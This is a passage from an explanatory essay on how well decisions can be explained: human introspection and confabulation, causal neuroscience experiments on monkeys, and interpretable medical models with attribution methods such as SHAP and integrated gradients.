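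The detergent study has a different weakness, which is that the experimenters could not tell which students had explained their answers correctly. If 10 per cent of students say "Tide" without the word pair and 20 per cent with it, about half of those who said it after learning the pair would have said it anyway, so a student who mentioned her mother's detergent may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people may often have been correct in saying that something else mattered more, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also admitted choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

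In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller objected that no evidence could count against the thesis as Nisbett and Wilson had stated it, because a wrong report supports it and a correct one can be attributed to a theory that happened to fit. The comparison with outsiders partly answers this objection, since the thesis would be weakened if people regularly did better than outsiders. Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson had defined causes in a way that made them impossible for participants to detect. An experimenter finds a cause by comparing groups, but a participant who has read only one version of a file has nothing to compare it with.

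Their other complaint was about statistics. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study and found clear evidence that the readers did have access to their own mental processes. One reason for caution is that each correlation in the table rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. A measured correlation of 0.14 is then compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.85 and 0.91. Averages also hide differences between individuals. If the spilled coffee had put off one reader far more than the rest, and she had said so, her accuracy would not have shown up. Smith and Miller recommended that researchers ask when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do.

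Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in "Verbal Reports as Data" (1980) that people can accurately report the information they are attending to, especially if they speak while they work. A later "why" question asks for an explanation, which people may have to infer. This accounts for the shoppers' mistakes without implying that everything people say about their thinking is unreliable. If the officer talked aloud as he went through the file, his commentary would be good evidence of what he looked at and in what order. But he might not mention the accent, and his commentary would not show how much each figure influenced his decision.

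*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article in *Philosophy*, defends introspection against sceptics who rely on the stocking study. It argues that they expect introspection to reveal what caused a mental process, when its proper object is the process itself, and that they mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. On this view, a shopper might have been well aware of comparing the stockings, hesitating and settling on one, without knowing what caused the choice.

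Many philosophers would accept at least part of this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few current accounts of privileged self-knowledge are mainly about the causes of behaviour. But even if the stocking study doesn't undermine introspection, that doesn't make the shoppers' explanations any more accurate. The interviewers asked what caused the choice, and the loan applicant is asking the same about the loan decision.

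### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking study showed a pattern across 52 people, but it could not prove that any one of them was wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to do this for individuals in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. An experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked why they had picked it. On three of the fifteen trials, he used a conjuring trick, with a second card hidden behind the first, to hand over the face the participant had just rejected.

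Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time. Afterwards the researchers questioned them, revealed the trick and let them pick out any photographs they thought were the wrong ones. Even counting these later and sometimes doubtful detections, participants noticed no more than 26 per cent of the swaps. They noticed somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces were less alike. Of those who had noticed nothing, 84 per cent believed they would have spotted such a swap. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

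Most participants then explained the choice they had not made. Independent raters, who did not know which explanations followed a swap, judged those explanations to be as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Some explanations fitted only the rejected face. One participant who had chosen a dark-haired woman, for example, said he loved blondes. If he meant it, this was confabulation, a false account given without intent to deceive. A few people described the face they had originally chosen, praising a smile while looking at a solemn photograph. Many explanations were too general to classify, such as that the woman had a nice face.

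Johansson and colleagues suggested that people may also confabulate in ordinary cases, because participants' explanations sounded much the same whether or not the option they chose had been swapped for another. However, true and false explanations can sound alike, so the similarity shows only that listeners cannot tell them apart.

The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. Hall et al. (2010) let people taste jams and smell teas, then secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even with jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

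But people may notice a swap and say nothing. They may think they pointed to the wrong picture, or feel awkward about accusing the experimenter. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 64 people by measuring their pupils, which widen when someone is surprised. The participants chose between pictures on a screen, and in eight of the thirty trials the computer then showed them the one they had turned down. Their pupils widened after these swaps whether or not they reported the swap. In a memory test afterwards, they picked out swaps they had not mentioned at the time.

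Grassi and colleagues conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than the earlier work suggested. If someone notices the swap and plays along, she may be inventing her explanation out of politeness, so it tells us little about self-knowledge. Their evidence is good but not decisive. A brain might register a surprise without the person becoming aware of it, and participants took the memory test after learning about the swaps, which may have affected what they remembered. In the first experiment, only 11 people supplied pupil data for swaps that they neither reported nor picked out later. It seems likely that some people in these experiments confabulate and others notice but keep quiet, though nobody has yet established the proportions.

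Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, studied when people accept a swapped choice as their own. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 30 people who watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and freely chose which to concentrate on. The two images grew clearer and fainter in turn, so the rhythm in the recording depended on which one the person was attending to. A computer used this rhythm to work out which image the person had chosen, then displayed that image on three-quarters of the trials and the other image on the rest. Participants then reported which image they had chosen and how sure they were.

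When the display contradicted the computer's record, people who accepted the display were more confident than people who stuck to their original choice. People tended to accept it when the brain signals behind their choice had been weak and unsteady. Those signals still influenced what people reported, though less than the display did. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine internal evidence with outside cues when they report on a decision. If so, Nisbett and Wilson were right that people rely heavily on what seems plausible from outside, though they were wrong to leave out internal evidence.

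In trials where the researchers had told people which image to watch, the computer identified the image correctly only 78 per cent of the time. Whenever it misread a free choice, the supposedly false display was true, and a person who confidently agreed with it was right. Such errors are most likely when the signals are weak, so some of the answers counted as confident confabulations may have been accurate reports.

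### Split-brain patients

Some of the most striking confabulations come from patients in whom surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibres between the brain's hemispheres. Usually only their left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere can receive information that the other lacks. Michael Gazzaniga showed a chicken claw to one patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right. From a set of pictures, the patient then chose a chicken with his right hand and a snow shovel with his left. The shovel matched the snowy scene, but his speaking hemisphere had not seen that scene. He explained that a shovel is useful for cleaning out a chicken shed.

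Gazzaniga could be confident this was false because he had controlled what each hemisphere saw. The case shows that a brain can produce a fluent explanation without the information it needs. It is weak evidence about healthy people, because the operation had cut the route that would have carried that information to the speaking hemisphere. The loan officer's brain has that route intact, but that does not show he uses it when he explains a refusal.

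### What it takes to expose a false explanation

To show that an explanation was false, these researchers needed evidence other than the explanation itself. Johansson and colleagues knew which photograph the participant had pointed to. Nisbett and Wilson compared students who had learned the word pairs with a control group who had not.

A record of what someone chose can rule out an explanation that doesn't fit the choice, but it cannot confirm one that does. When participants received the right photograph and said they liked the hair, Johansson and colleagues could not check whether the hair was why they had chosen it. A bank has the same problem with its officer. If he says he refused the applicant because she had no income, the income recorded in her file proves him wrong. If he blames her debts, the file is consistent with his explanation even if he refused her because of her accent.

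To test whether accent affects the decision, the bank could play a recorded interview to two groups of 100 officers, changing only the applicant's accent. Suppose that 30 officers refuse her when she has a local accent and 45 when she has a foreign one. If the groups are otherwise alike, the foreign accent made the difference for at least 15 of those 45, though the comparison would not show which ones. All 45 might sincerely say they refused her because of her debts.

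The bank could learn more about one officer by giving him hundreds of invented files and comparing what he said he relied on with what his decisions revealed. Psychologists made a similar comparison in 2025 using people's attribute weights, which measure how much each property of an option counts in a person's choices. An officer's attribute weights would show how he usually decides, but he may have decided differently when he refused this applicant.

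## Tracing a choice to brain cells

Neuroscientists can try to explain a decision without asking whoever made it. To give a causal explanation, they would have to identify the brain cells involved, work out what their activity represents, and show that changing this activity changes the choice. Nobody can do this for a loan officer's refusal. Researchers have come closest with a much simpler decision, in which a monkey judges which way a cloud of dots is moving.

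### The moving-dots task

*Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) describes experiments in which a monkey kept its gaze on a central point while dots flickered in a patch to one side. Some of the dots moved together in one direction and the rest appeared at random places. After a second or two the dots vanished, and the monkey reported the direction by looking at one of two lights. It got a drink if it was right. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the share of dots that moved together. In one session, the monkey needed 6.1 per cent of the dots to move together to be right 82 per cent of the time.

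The team studied the middle temporal area, or MT, a brain region that processes vision. More than 90 per cent of its neurons (nerve cells) fire most when something moves in a particular direction, and neurons that respond most to the same direction sit together in columns. The researchers recorded 60 of these neurons while monkeys made their decisions. They then calculated how well an observer could do the task using only the firing of one neuron and of an imagined second neuron that responded most to the opposite direction. For 76 per cent of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. MT therefore carried enough information for the decision, but the monkey might not have been using it.

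To find out, Salzman, Britten and Newsome passed a tiny current through a column while the monkey watched the dots. They did this on a random half of the trials, so the monkey could not anticipate it. If the neurons preferred upward motion, the monkey should choose "up" more often with the current on. The current had a statistically significant effect at 30 of the 62 sites tested in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 it shifted choices towards the neurons' preferred direction. The shift was as large as if another 7.7 per cent of the dots had moved that way at one site, and 20.1 per cent at another. The monkeys got a drink only for reporting the dots correctly, so they had nothing to gain from following the current.

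The current probably did not bias the monkey's choices just by making its eyes move, because the position of the lights varied from one experiment to the next and had no fixed relation to the direction of motion. The effect also shrank or disappeared when the dots were in a part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons did not cover. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart biased choices in opposite directions. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, add that a current eight times stronger removed the bias and made the monkeys worse at the task.

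Damaging MT also affected the monkeys' judgements. The day after the team injected a toxin into a small part of it, one monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together on the affected side of its visual field, but its judgements on the other side were normal. It recovered within a week of daily practice. Another monkey recovered only partly after the team destroyed all of MT in one hemisphere. MT normally contributes to these decisions, but other parts of the brain can take over some of its work.

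### Adding up the evidence

MT's firing follows the dots from moment to moment, whereas the monkey makes a single choice. Many researchers describe the step in between as evidence accumulation: the brain keeps a running total of the evidence and decides when the total reaches a threshold. In its simplest form,

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + v + nₜ

Here xₜ is the total after step t, and the total starts at zero. The drift, v, is the average evidence per step, which is larger when more dots move together. The term nₜ is random noise. The decider chooses "right" if the total reaches B and "left" if it falls to −B.

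Suppose B is 3 and a weak rightward motion gives a drift of 0.5. The table follows one decision. The last column shows the same decision with the same noise, but with an electric current adding another 0.5 at every step.

| Step | Noise | Total | Total with current |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | −1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.1: "right" |
| 4 | 1.1 | 3.2: "right" | |

The current makes the decision come one step sooner. In later experiments, stimulating MT likewise made monkeys faster to choose the neurons' preferred direction and slower to choose the opposite one. The model can also produce mistakes. If the noise in the first two steps had been −1.9 and −2.2, the total would have fallen to −3.1, and the same dots would have led to "left". A higher threshold makes such mistakes rarer, because the noise has more time to average out, but also slows decisions.

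If the model is right, the full causal explanation of a choice includes the dots, the threshold and the noise. On a hard trial the noise may determine the choice, in which case no reason the decider could give would explain why it chose "left" this time and "right" the time before.

### A brain area that tracks the decision

The obvious place to look for the running total was the lateral intraparietal area, or LIP, which helps direct the eyes. During the dots task, many of its neurons fire faster and faster as the monkey watches, and the increase is steeper when the motion is stronger, as it should be for a running total. For years, much of what neuroscientists believed about decisions came from studying LIP.

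In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) tested whether LIP's activity causes the choice. They first measured how closely neurons in MT and LIP tracked the choices of two monkeys, using choice probability, which compares a neuron's firing on trials where the dots were the same but the monkey chose differently. A value of 0.5 means the neuron's firing is unrelated to the choice, and 1 means it predicts the choice perfectly. The average was 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

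The researchers then silenced each area with a drug. Silencing MT cut the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 per cent. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7 per cent, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, even though the researchers had injected the drug where they had found neurons that tracked the decision. The drug was clearly working, because in another task, where the monkeys could look at either of two remembered positions, they chose the one on the affected side less often. In one session, the share of choices to that side fell from 56 to 31 per cent.

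The area whose activity correlated more closely with the decision therefore had much less effect on it. Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's signals may be feedback from a decision computed elsewhere, in which case they would reflect the decision without causing it.

But other areas may have taken over LIP's function when the drug silenced it. Katz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found none. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced about one and a half times as much tissue in four monkeys and followed their choices from the first trial. At first, all four chose the target on the affected side less often. This bias faded over a few hundred trials, although LIP was still silent. It was also weaker in later sessions in the three monkeys that received the same drug. Jeurissen and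 colleagues conclude that a part of the brain can cause a decision without being necessary for it.

So LIP probably contributes to these decisions in an undisturbed brain, though monkeys soon manage without it. But it may not apply the threshold. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that when researchers silenced the superior colliculus, a deeper brain structure that helps control eye movements, LIP's activity climbed for longer and reached a higher level before the monkey committed to a choice. This suggests that the mechanism for ending the decision comes after LIP.

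Researchers could not have learned any of this from LIP's correlation with choices. The same problem arises in MT, where Cicmil and Krug describe neurons that responded to small differences in depth precisely enough to account for a monkey's performance on a fine depth task. Yet stimulating MT changed the monkey's judgements of large differences in depth but not small ones.

### The readiness potential in people

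Experimenters can do very little of this in people. Putting electrodes in a healthy volunteer's brain would be unethical because it risks infection and damage, so researchers mostly do direct stimulation in patients who need brain surgery anyway, such as people with severe epilepsy. Doctors choose where the electrodes go and how much time is left for research. Cicmil and Krug report that when one team stimulated face-selective areas, two-thirds of the sites produced face-related hallucinations or disrupted the naming of familiar faces. Another team stimulated a face area and produced either no effect or a simple spot of light. Researchers can also influence the brain from outside the skull with magnetic pulses or weak currents, but they cannot target a single column of neurons this way.

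Most evidence about human decisions therefore comes from recordings, which can be hard to interpret. In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the electrical potential over the scalp changes slowly for a second or more before people move voluntarily. They called this change the readiness potential. Benjamin Libet and his colleagues used it in an experiment published as *Time of conscious intention to act* (1983). People moved whenever they felt like it while watching a spot go round a clock face, and afterwards said where the spot had been when they first felt the urge to move. Libet estimated that the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, and that the reported urge came about 200 milliseconds before it. He concluded that the brain starts a voluntary act before the person is aware of intending it.

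That conclusion assumes that the beginning of the build-up is the beginning of the act. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that it need not be. They used an accumulator with a leak, k, which drains away part of the total at every step:

xₜ = xₜ₋₁ + v − kxₜ₋₁ + nₜ

Without noise, this total settles at v/k. If v/k is just below the threshold, the person will move only when random fluctuations carry the total over it. Researchers see the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. This selects moments when the fluctuations had just risen to the threshold, so the average rises smoothly even if the brain did not start preparing to move when the rise began. Averaging the water level before every wave that came over a sea wall would also show a steady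 rise.

Schurger and colleagues repeated Libet's task and fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. The fitted model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential. They then interrupted people with unpredictable clicks and told them to move as soon as they heard one. If the potential fluctuates all the time, people should respond fastest when it already happens to be near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a build-up that had started before the click.

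On this account, the brain commits to moving only about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report the urge to move. Libet's data would then not show that the decision comes before the urge. But a good fit does not prove that the brain works this way, and researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential means. Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Neural Mechanisms of Self-Generated Action Sequences*, recorded it in 25 people solving a puzzle. The build-up was more sustained before moves people had worked out themselves than before moves they had merely followed, especially at the first move of a sequence. This suggests that the readiness potential partly reflects planning.

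It is also unclear whether any of this applies to a decision like the loan officer's. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* reports finding a clear readiness potential before arbitrary choices and detecting none before deliberate ones, though the statistical evidence for its absence was inconclusive. None of these experiments altered the potential to see whether the movement changed, as Salzman and his colleagues had done with MT.

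### Applying the methods to a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether poor access to the brain explains these difficulties by studying a machine that they could record and alter completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip found in early home computers. The simulation reproduced the behaviour of all 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) as the chip started up three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

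Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two numbers to a circuit that adds them. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. If the methods of neuroscience work, they should recover at least part of this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any of a further 186 stopped only one game. The transistors perform small, general operations, such as part of an addition, and other games would probably need a different selection of them. But a researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might claim to have found a "Donkey Kong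 transistor".

The claim "Donkey Kong would have started if this transistor had been working" is causal and true, and an intervention supports it. It also identifies a difference between the games. But it doesn't explain what the transistor does, so it doesn't help anyone predict what would happen in a fourth game.

The other methods also found real patterns. Some transistors switched at rates that depended on the brightness of the latest dot on the screen, much as neurons in MT respond to a direction, but they had no direct role in setting the brightness. Average activity in parts of the chip showed rhythms that resembled brain waves, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation. Another statistical method tested whether activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. It found some of the true connections, but it missed a real influence and suggested communication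 between two parts that work independently. The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal for reading from or writing to memory. None of the methods revealed how the chip fetches, decodes and carries out instructions.

Neuroscientists can object that a brain, unlike a microprocessor, was not designed, has cells far more varied than transistors, and may have more specialised areas. Jonas and Kording accept that the differences between chips and brains call for caution, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is small, has one type of transistor, and does exactly the same thing every time.

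A better defence is that starting a video game involves several of the chip's functions at once, whereas a good experiment isolates one ability. The dots task isolates the perception of motion, and Newsome and colleagues knew which direction the neurons preferred before they stimulated them. Jonas and Kording largely agree. They say that disabling transistors would have taught them more if they had controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running, and that someone who already knew about adding circuits could have searched for one. They criticise collecting ever more data without such a theory. In a story by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, an engineer traces a radio's circuit, while a biologist removes a transistor from each of a hundred radios and reports that they buzz. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already used this story to argue that theory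 about mechanisms is important.

### What complete access gives

A neural network is as open to investigation as the simulated chip. An engineer can read or overwrite any single activation in the bank's network, as researchers have since done in language models, and rerun the same application with nothing else changed. Katz and colleagues, by contrast, recorded 200 neurons in LIP, a tiny fraction of the area, and their drug silenced everything within about two and a half millimetres. A monkey is never in the same state twice, so neuroscientists have to compare averages over many trials, and an average may hide what caused a particular choice.

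Repetition also removes one of the problems with LIP. The monkeys adapted over hundreds of trials, but a network's parameters stay fixed unless somebody trains it further, so it cannot learn to work around the damage between runs. The network may still contain two routes to the same output. Even if the engineer blocks one and the output is still "refuse", the blocked route may have contributed to the original refusal. She can check by blocking both, if she knows where the other one is.

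She can't find it by trying everything. Testing the chip's transistors one by one takes 3,510 experiments per game, but testing every pair takes about 6.2 million. A network with a million activations has about 500 billion pairs. She needs some idea of what to look for, and she can't assume that training has produced anything as tidy as an adding circuit.

An intervention also does not always show how the network normally works. If the engineer sets an activation to a value that no real application produces, she may only disrupt the network, as the stronger current disrupted the monkeys' judgements. Even a realistic change leaves her with the problem of the Donkey Kong transistor. If lowering one activation changes the applicant's "refuse" to "approve", she has found a cause of the refusal, but she does not yet know whether the activation represents heavy debts, a late hour or some mixture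 that has no name. To find out, she has to see which applications raise it, and then test her interpretation on other applications.

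## Two medical models that relied on misleading patterns

An engineer would have less to investigate if a model were interpretable, meaning simple enough for a person to see how each input affects the output. Researchers disagree about whether to require interpretable models in medicine, and two cases come up often in the debate. In both, models predicted well by using patterns that would have misled anyone who acted on them.

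### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large project examined whether machine learning could help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. A model would predict each patient's probability of dying, and doctors would admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of patients, they reached 0.86, while logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up a contribution from each input, reached 0.77.

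The project chose logistic regression anyway, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another method in the project produced written rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that was keeping patients with asthma alive.

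The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining. They were more worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. Perhaps pregnant women had also received unusually intensive treatment, so a network would recommend sending them home too. Logistic regression had also learned to associate asthma with lower risk, but the researchers could see its parameter for asthma and change it by hand.

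### Reading and editing a curve

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data from the project, covering 14,199 patients, of whom about 11 per cent had died. They used a generalized additive model, which is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. If p is the probability of death, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone, and each x is an input, such as age or temperature. Each f is a curve, fitted during training, that adds or subtracts points depending on the value of its input. A few terms take two inputs because some inputs matter in combination. For example, cancer added most to the predicted risk of the youngest patients. The pneumonia model had 46 single-input curves and ten two-input terms.

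A doctor can read the curve for age directly. It is flat at −0.27 up to about 50, reaches zero at about 70, and climbs to 0.35 at 86. On the curve for temperature, a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point. A starting score of about −2.2 corresponds to a risk of 10 per cent. If an 86-year-old has such a fever and her other values add nothing, her score is −2.2 + 0.35 + 1 = −0.85, which is a risk of about 30 per cent.

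Suppose the patient also has asthma, and that the asthma curve subtracts 0.4 (an invented figure). Her score falls to −1.25 and her predicted risk to 22 per cent. A doctor who sees this curve will know something is wrong. The doctor can set the curve to zero, which brings the prediction back to 30 per cent, or redraw it so that asthma adds 0.4, which gives 39 per cent. The other curves don't change. Each curve averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one doesn't raise or lower the predictions overall.

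The other curves revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape because hospital staff had recorded every normal heart rate as zero. Predicted risk also jumped slightly at ages 67 and 86. The first jump might reflect changes in activity or health insurance after retirement. The second might mean that doctors treat people over 85 differently, or it might be noise.

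The readable model had an AUC of 0.857 on these patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract about the same work, reports that the model was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. But such models become harder to read as they grow. Caruana and colleagues built another one, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. That was too many terms for anyone to study, so the researchers sorted them by how much each one added to a particular patient's risk and read the top few.

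### The prediction and the patient

If someone changes "asthma" to "no asthma" in the patient's record and runs the unedited model again, her predicted risk goes up. "Asthma lowered her score by 0.4" is therefore a faithful explanation of the prediction, but it is a false explanation of her actual risk, because asthma does not protect anyone from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading their curves as showing what causes patients' actual risk. The curves reflect correlations, and some would change shape if researchers retrained the model with another input added or removed.

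In Pearl's notation, the model estimates P(death | asthma) in hospitals that gave asthma patients intensive care. A doctor considering sending the patient home needs P(death | asthma, do(send home)), and the records contain little evidence about that because so few asthma patients went home.

This also means that an ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the problem. Researchers normally test a model on patients kept out of training, but those patients had been treated in the same hospitals, so the asthma pattern made the predictions for them *more* accurate. To spot the mistake, somebody had to read the rule or the curve and know enough medicine to object. A doctor could easily overlook an error that looked plausible. The data also don't show how high the redrawn curve should be. Deleting the asthma curve may leave part of the pattern in place, because wheezing was another of the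 model's inputs.

### X-ray networks that recognised the hospital

The inputs from an X-ray are the brightnesses of tens of thousands of pixels, rather than named variables like age and asthma. No doctor could make sense of a curve for a single pixel, so researchers have mostly used neural networks for images.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. The network detected pneumonia with an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

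Pneumonia appeared in 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 per cent of the NIH images. A model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient would have had an AUC of 0.861. A second network, trained to identify the hospital system, was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the images from both places, so the X-rays contained enough information to do this. The network relied partly on a metal token that technicians put in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side. But when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 per cent certainty.

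To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues first selected training patients so that 5 per cent had pneumonia at each hospital system. The resulting network did about equally well on new images from the two systems (AUC 0.739) and on images from Indiana (0.732). They then selected patients so that nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. The AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from the two systems and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise, since only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. Still, this experiment is much better evidence than the original drop in accuracy, because the researchers chose the training sets to differ only in where the patients with pneumonia came from.

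DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) studied a more extreme version of the problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Early in the pandemic, several teams announced networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so a network could separate the two groups using any feature that differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues built similar networks, which had an AUC above 0.99 on new images from the same sources but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from elsewhere, losing roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

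They then made heat maps, which colour each part of an image by how much it contributed to the output. The maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also the side markers, the corners of the picture and the diaphragm. To test the markers' effect, the researchers swapped them between a positive and a negative image. In the negative image, the new marker raised the network's predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. In the positive image, the swap lowered the probability only slightly, to just under 99 per cent. Both changes were larger than almost all of those produced by 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. This intervention showed that the marker was a cause of the output, though not the only one.

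DeGrave told the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, that clinical use of such networks was probably "rare or nonexistent". Doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test instead.

### How attribution methods produce their scores

The heat maps came from an attribution method. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how fast the output would change if one input changed slightly. For the bank's rule, the gradient is 1 for income, −2 for debt payments and 0 for the hour. For an X-ray network, a computer calculates the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixel accordingly.

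Gradients describe only tiny changes. If a network is already almost certain, making a marker slightly fainter may do nothing, even though erasing it would change the output a great deal. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by starting from a baseline b, such as a black image, and gradually turning it into the real image x. For pixel i, the score is

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × (average gradient for pixel i along the way)

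DeGrave and colleagues used a version that averages over many baselines. Another popular method, Grad-CAM, uses the gradients and activations of a late layer, which produces a blurrier map of whole regions.

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", needs no access to the inside of the network. It makes many altered copies of the input, for example by greying out different patches of an X-ray, and records the network's output for each. It then fits a simple additive formula to these results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The numbers in the formula are the scores. Because the scores describe the formula, they are only as accurate as its fit to the network's behaviour near that one image.

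The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide a payment among people who had earned it together. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk from two inputs, A and B. Its output is 0.2 with neither input, 0.5 with A alone, 0.3 with B alone and 0.9 with both. A's credit depends on whether it is added first or second, so the method averages over both orders.

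| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two scores add up to 0.7, the difference between the output with both inputs and the output with neither. This makes them attractive for dividing credit, but they are easy to misunderstand. A's score is 0.45, but removing A from this patient's record would lower her predicted risk by 0.6, from 0.9 to 0.3. The Shapley value averages that drop with the effect A would have had on a patient without B.

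The pneumonia data has 46 inputs, which gives about 70 trillion combinations to try. Programs such as SHAP, the best-known software for Shapley values, therefore usually estimate the scores from a sample of combinations. They also need a way to represent an absent input. SHAP typically replaces it with values from other patients, which can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

### Tests of the methods from 2018 to 2022

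For years, researchers judged heat maps largely by eye. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested them more rigorously. They replaced the parameters of a network that recognised objects in photographs with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. If a heat map describes what a network has learned, this should change the map completely.

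Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM kept producing nearly the same maps as more of the network was scrambled. Their maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained network. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after much of the network had been scrambled, so a viewer could have mistaken the map for a good explanation, but the positive and negative scores within the outline no longer matched the original ones.

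In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise arbitrary answers. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as though the network had learned to recognise the digit by its shape.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results of the 2018 test depend on the task. If a photograph contains a single object, almost any method will highlight it, whether or not the network is trained. When the researchers put several objects in each picture and made only one of them relevant, guided backpropagation passed too. So a method that fails the test may still be useful elsewhere, and even a method that passes can still misdescribe what the network's parameters do, since the test only checks that the map depends on them.

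*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) raised a more general objection. It considered methods that meet two conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as in the Shapley example. And if the model merely adds together a separate effect for each input, each input must get the same score as it would on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The paper proved that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such scores can be no better than a coin toss for telling whether raising an input slightly would raise or lower the output.

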